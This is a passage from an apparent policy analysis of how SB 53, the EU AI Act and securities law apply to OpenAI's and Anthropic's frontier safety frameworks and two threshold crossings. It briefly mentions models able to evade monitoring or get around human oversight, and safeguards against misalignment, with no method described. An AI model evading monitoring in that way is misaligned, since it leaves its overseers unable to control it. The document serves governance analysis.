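| Highest cybersecurity level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific duty to halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Highest level for AI research | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace | Better than the best experts at most complex projects, and able to evade monitoring |
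| Outside experts | Outside testing when available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |

The legal document is stricter about how much harm counts because it follows California's definition. It is weaker on development because it covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight.

If OpenAI had continued all of its work on Astra in August without tightening security, it would have had great difficulty defending that under the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no specific instruction to halt, yet it is the document California could more easily have fined OpenAI for breaking.

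The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on a Preparedness Framework rule about safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework does not include that rule, so a critic who brought a similar complaint today would have a harder time showing that breaking the voluntary promise also violated state law.

Anthropic, too, has a separate document for complying with SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and it made its November designation under a different policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, calls the compliance framework weaker than the RSP and argues that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework would have barely constrained AI-accelerated research inside Anthropic.

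Neither company is completely free to ignore its voluntary document. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI said it was following the Preparedness Framework while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general could take action over that statement even if the promise to follow the framework was not enforceable.

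### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose that a precise commitment has a 20 percent chance of ending in a violation and a vague one has a 2 percent chance. With a $1 million fine, the vague wording saves an expected $180,000:

(0.20 − 0.02) × $1,000,000 = $180,000

No leading developer would rewrite its safety policy for that sum alone. With a possible European fine of €600 million, the same difference is worth €108 million, which any legal department would take seriously. Lawsuits and bad publicity could increase that amount.

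OpenAI's documents only partly fit this pattern. The words "may solicit" commit it to almost nothing, and its lawyers oversee updates to the legal document. But that document's cybersecurity tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions almost word for word, and OpenAI has to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. The law seems to have done more to encourage OpenAI to keep its most demanding promises in a separate document than to make them vaguer.

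Regulators can counter this by setting minimum standards for the wording. If signatories of the EU Code use risk tiers, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which has the same conditions as the top cybersecurity tier in the May text of the company's Frontier Governance Framework. To keep using tiers for such a model, OpenAI would have to define a level of danger beyond Critical.

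California could borrow this approach by requiring developers to specify, for instance, how much outside testing must follow when a model crosses a threshold. Without a minimum requirement, a developer that makes strict commitments takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises nothing specific.

### The share prospectus

Anthropic made its November designation in a document that exposes it to much larger claims than SB 53 does. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement or misleading omission that was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

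If investors buy 100 million shares at $50 each and a misleading statement about safety later causes the price to fall to $45, they lose $500 million. That is 500 times the maximum fine for one violation in California.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission also review a prospectus before the shares go on sale, and can ask the company to say more about its risks. National Law Review compared Anthropic's confidential drafts with the public filing to look for signs of such requests, but cautions that some changes reflect new events or the company's own choices. A regulator, a lawyer or new data could likewise have prompted the changes that Zinner traced in the passage about the automated-research threshold.

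The law often protects forecasts like Anthropic's if they come with adequate warnings, but the statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings. Opinions are still hard to challenge because investors would generally have to show that Anthropic did not believe its own determination, included a false fact in it, or misled them by leaving out facts about its basis.

Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. A company that accurately discloses a grave danger has met its duty to investors even if it does nothing about the danger. Investors could lose money if Anthropic exaggerated the pace of its research or hid a safety problem that later led to a ban, but a risk that falls entirely on other people may never affect the share price.

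### What anyone could have done about the two crossings

| Check | Astra, September | Anthropic's research, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Could test the model's skill and some safeguards; could not delay its release | Could confirm a rough doubling; could not publish much of the evidence |
| SB 53 | Public report at release; fines for breaking the legal framework or misleading the public | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use; fines on the same grounds |
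| RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act | Information, testing, and restrictions on sale in Europe | The same powers over models on the European market, but no limit on the pace of research |
| Securities law | No prospectus | Investors could sue over a misleading statement |

Outsiders with access to the model could verify the Astra designation fairly well by giving the model an unfamiliar browser and seeing whether it broke in. Checking whether OpenAI's internal safeguards were strong enough was much harder, since that required access to its training systems and a standard for judging the safeguards. If the European Commission had found the release unacceptably risky, it could have restricted sales in Europe, though probably not within the two days between the designation and the release.

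Anthropic's designation was harder to verify because it rested on a forecast, and it gave authorities less to enforce. Even if an outsider had proved in July that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, no American statute would have required the company to slow down.

Regulators cannot stop training or internal use before anyone has been harmed. Mathur reports that the legislation Amodei proposed on November 30 would let them block both if they found the risk unacceptable. Crossing a threshold would then trigger a decision by someone other than the developer. None of the instruments in force that fall provided for this while a model was still inside the company.
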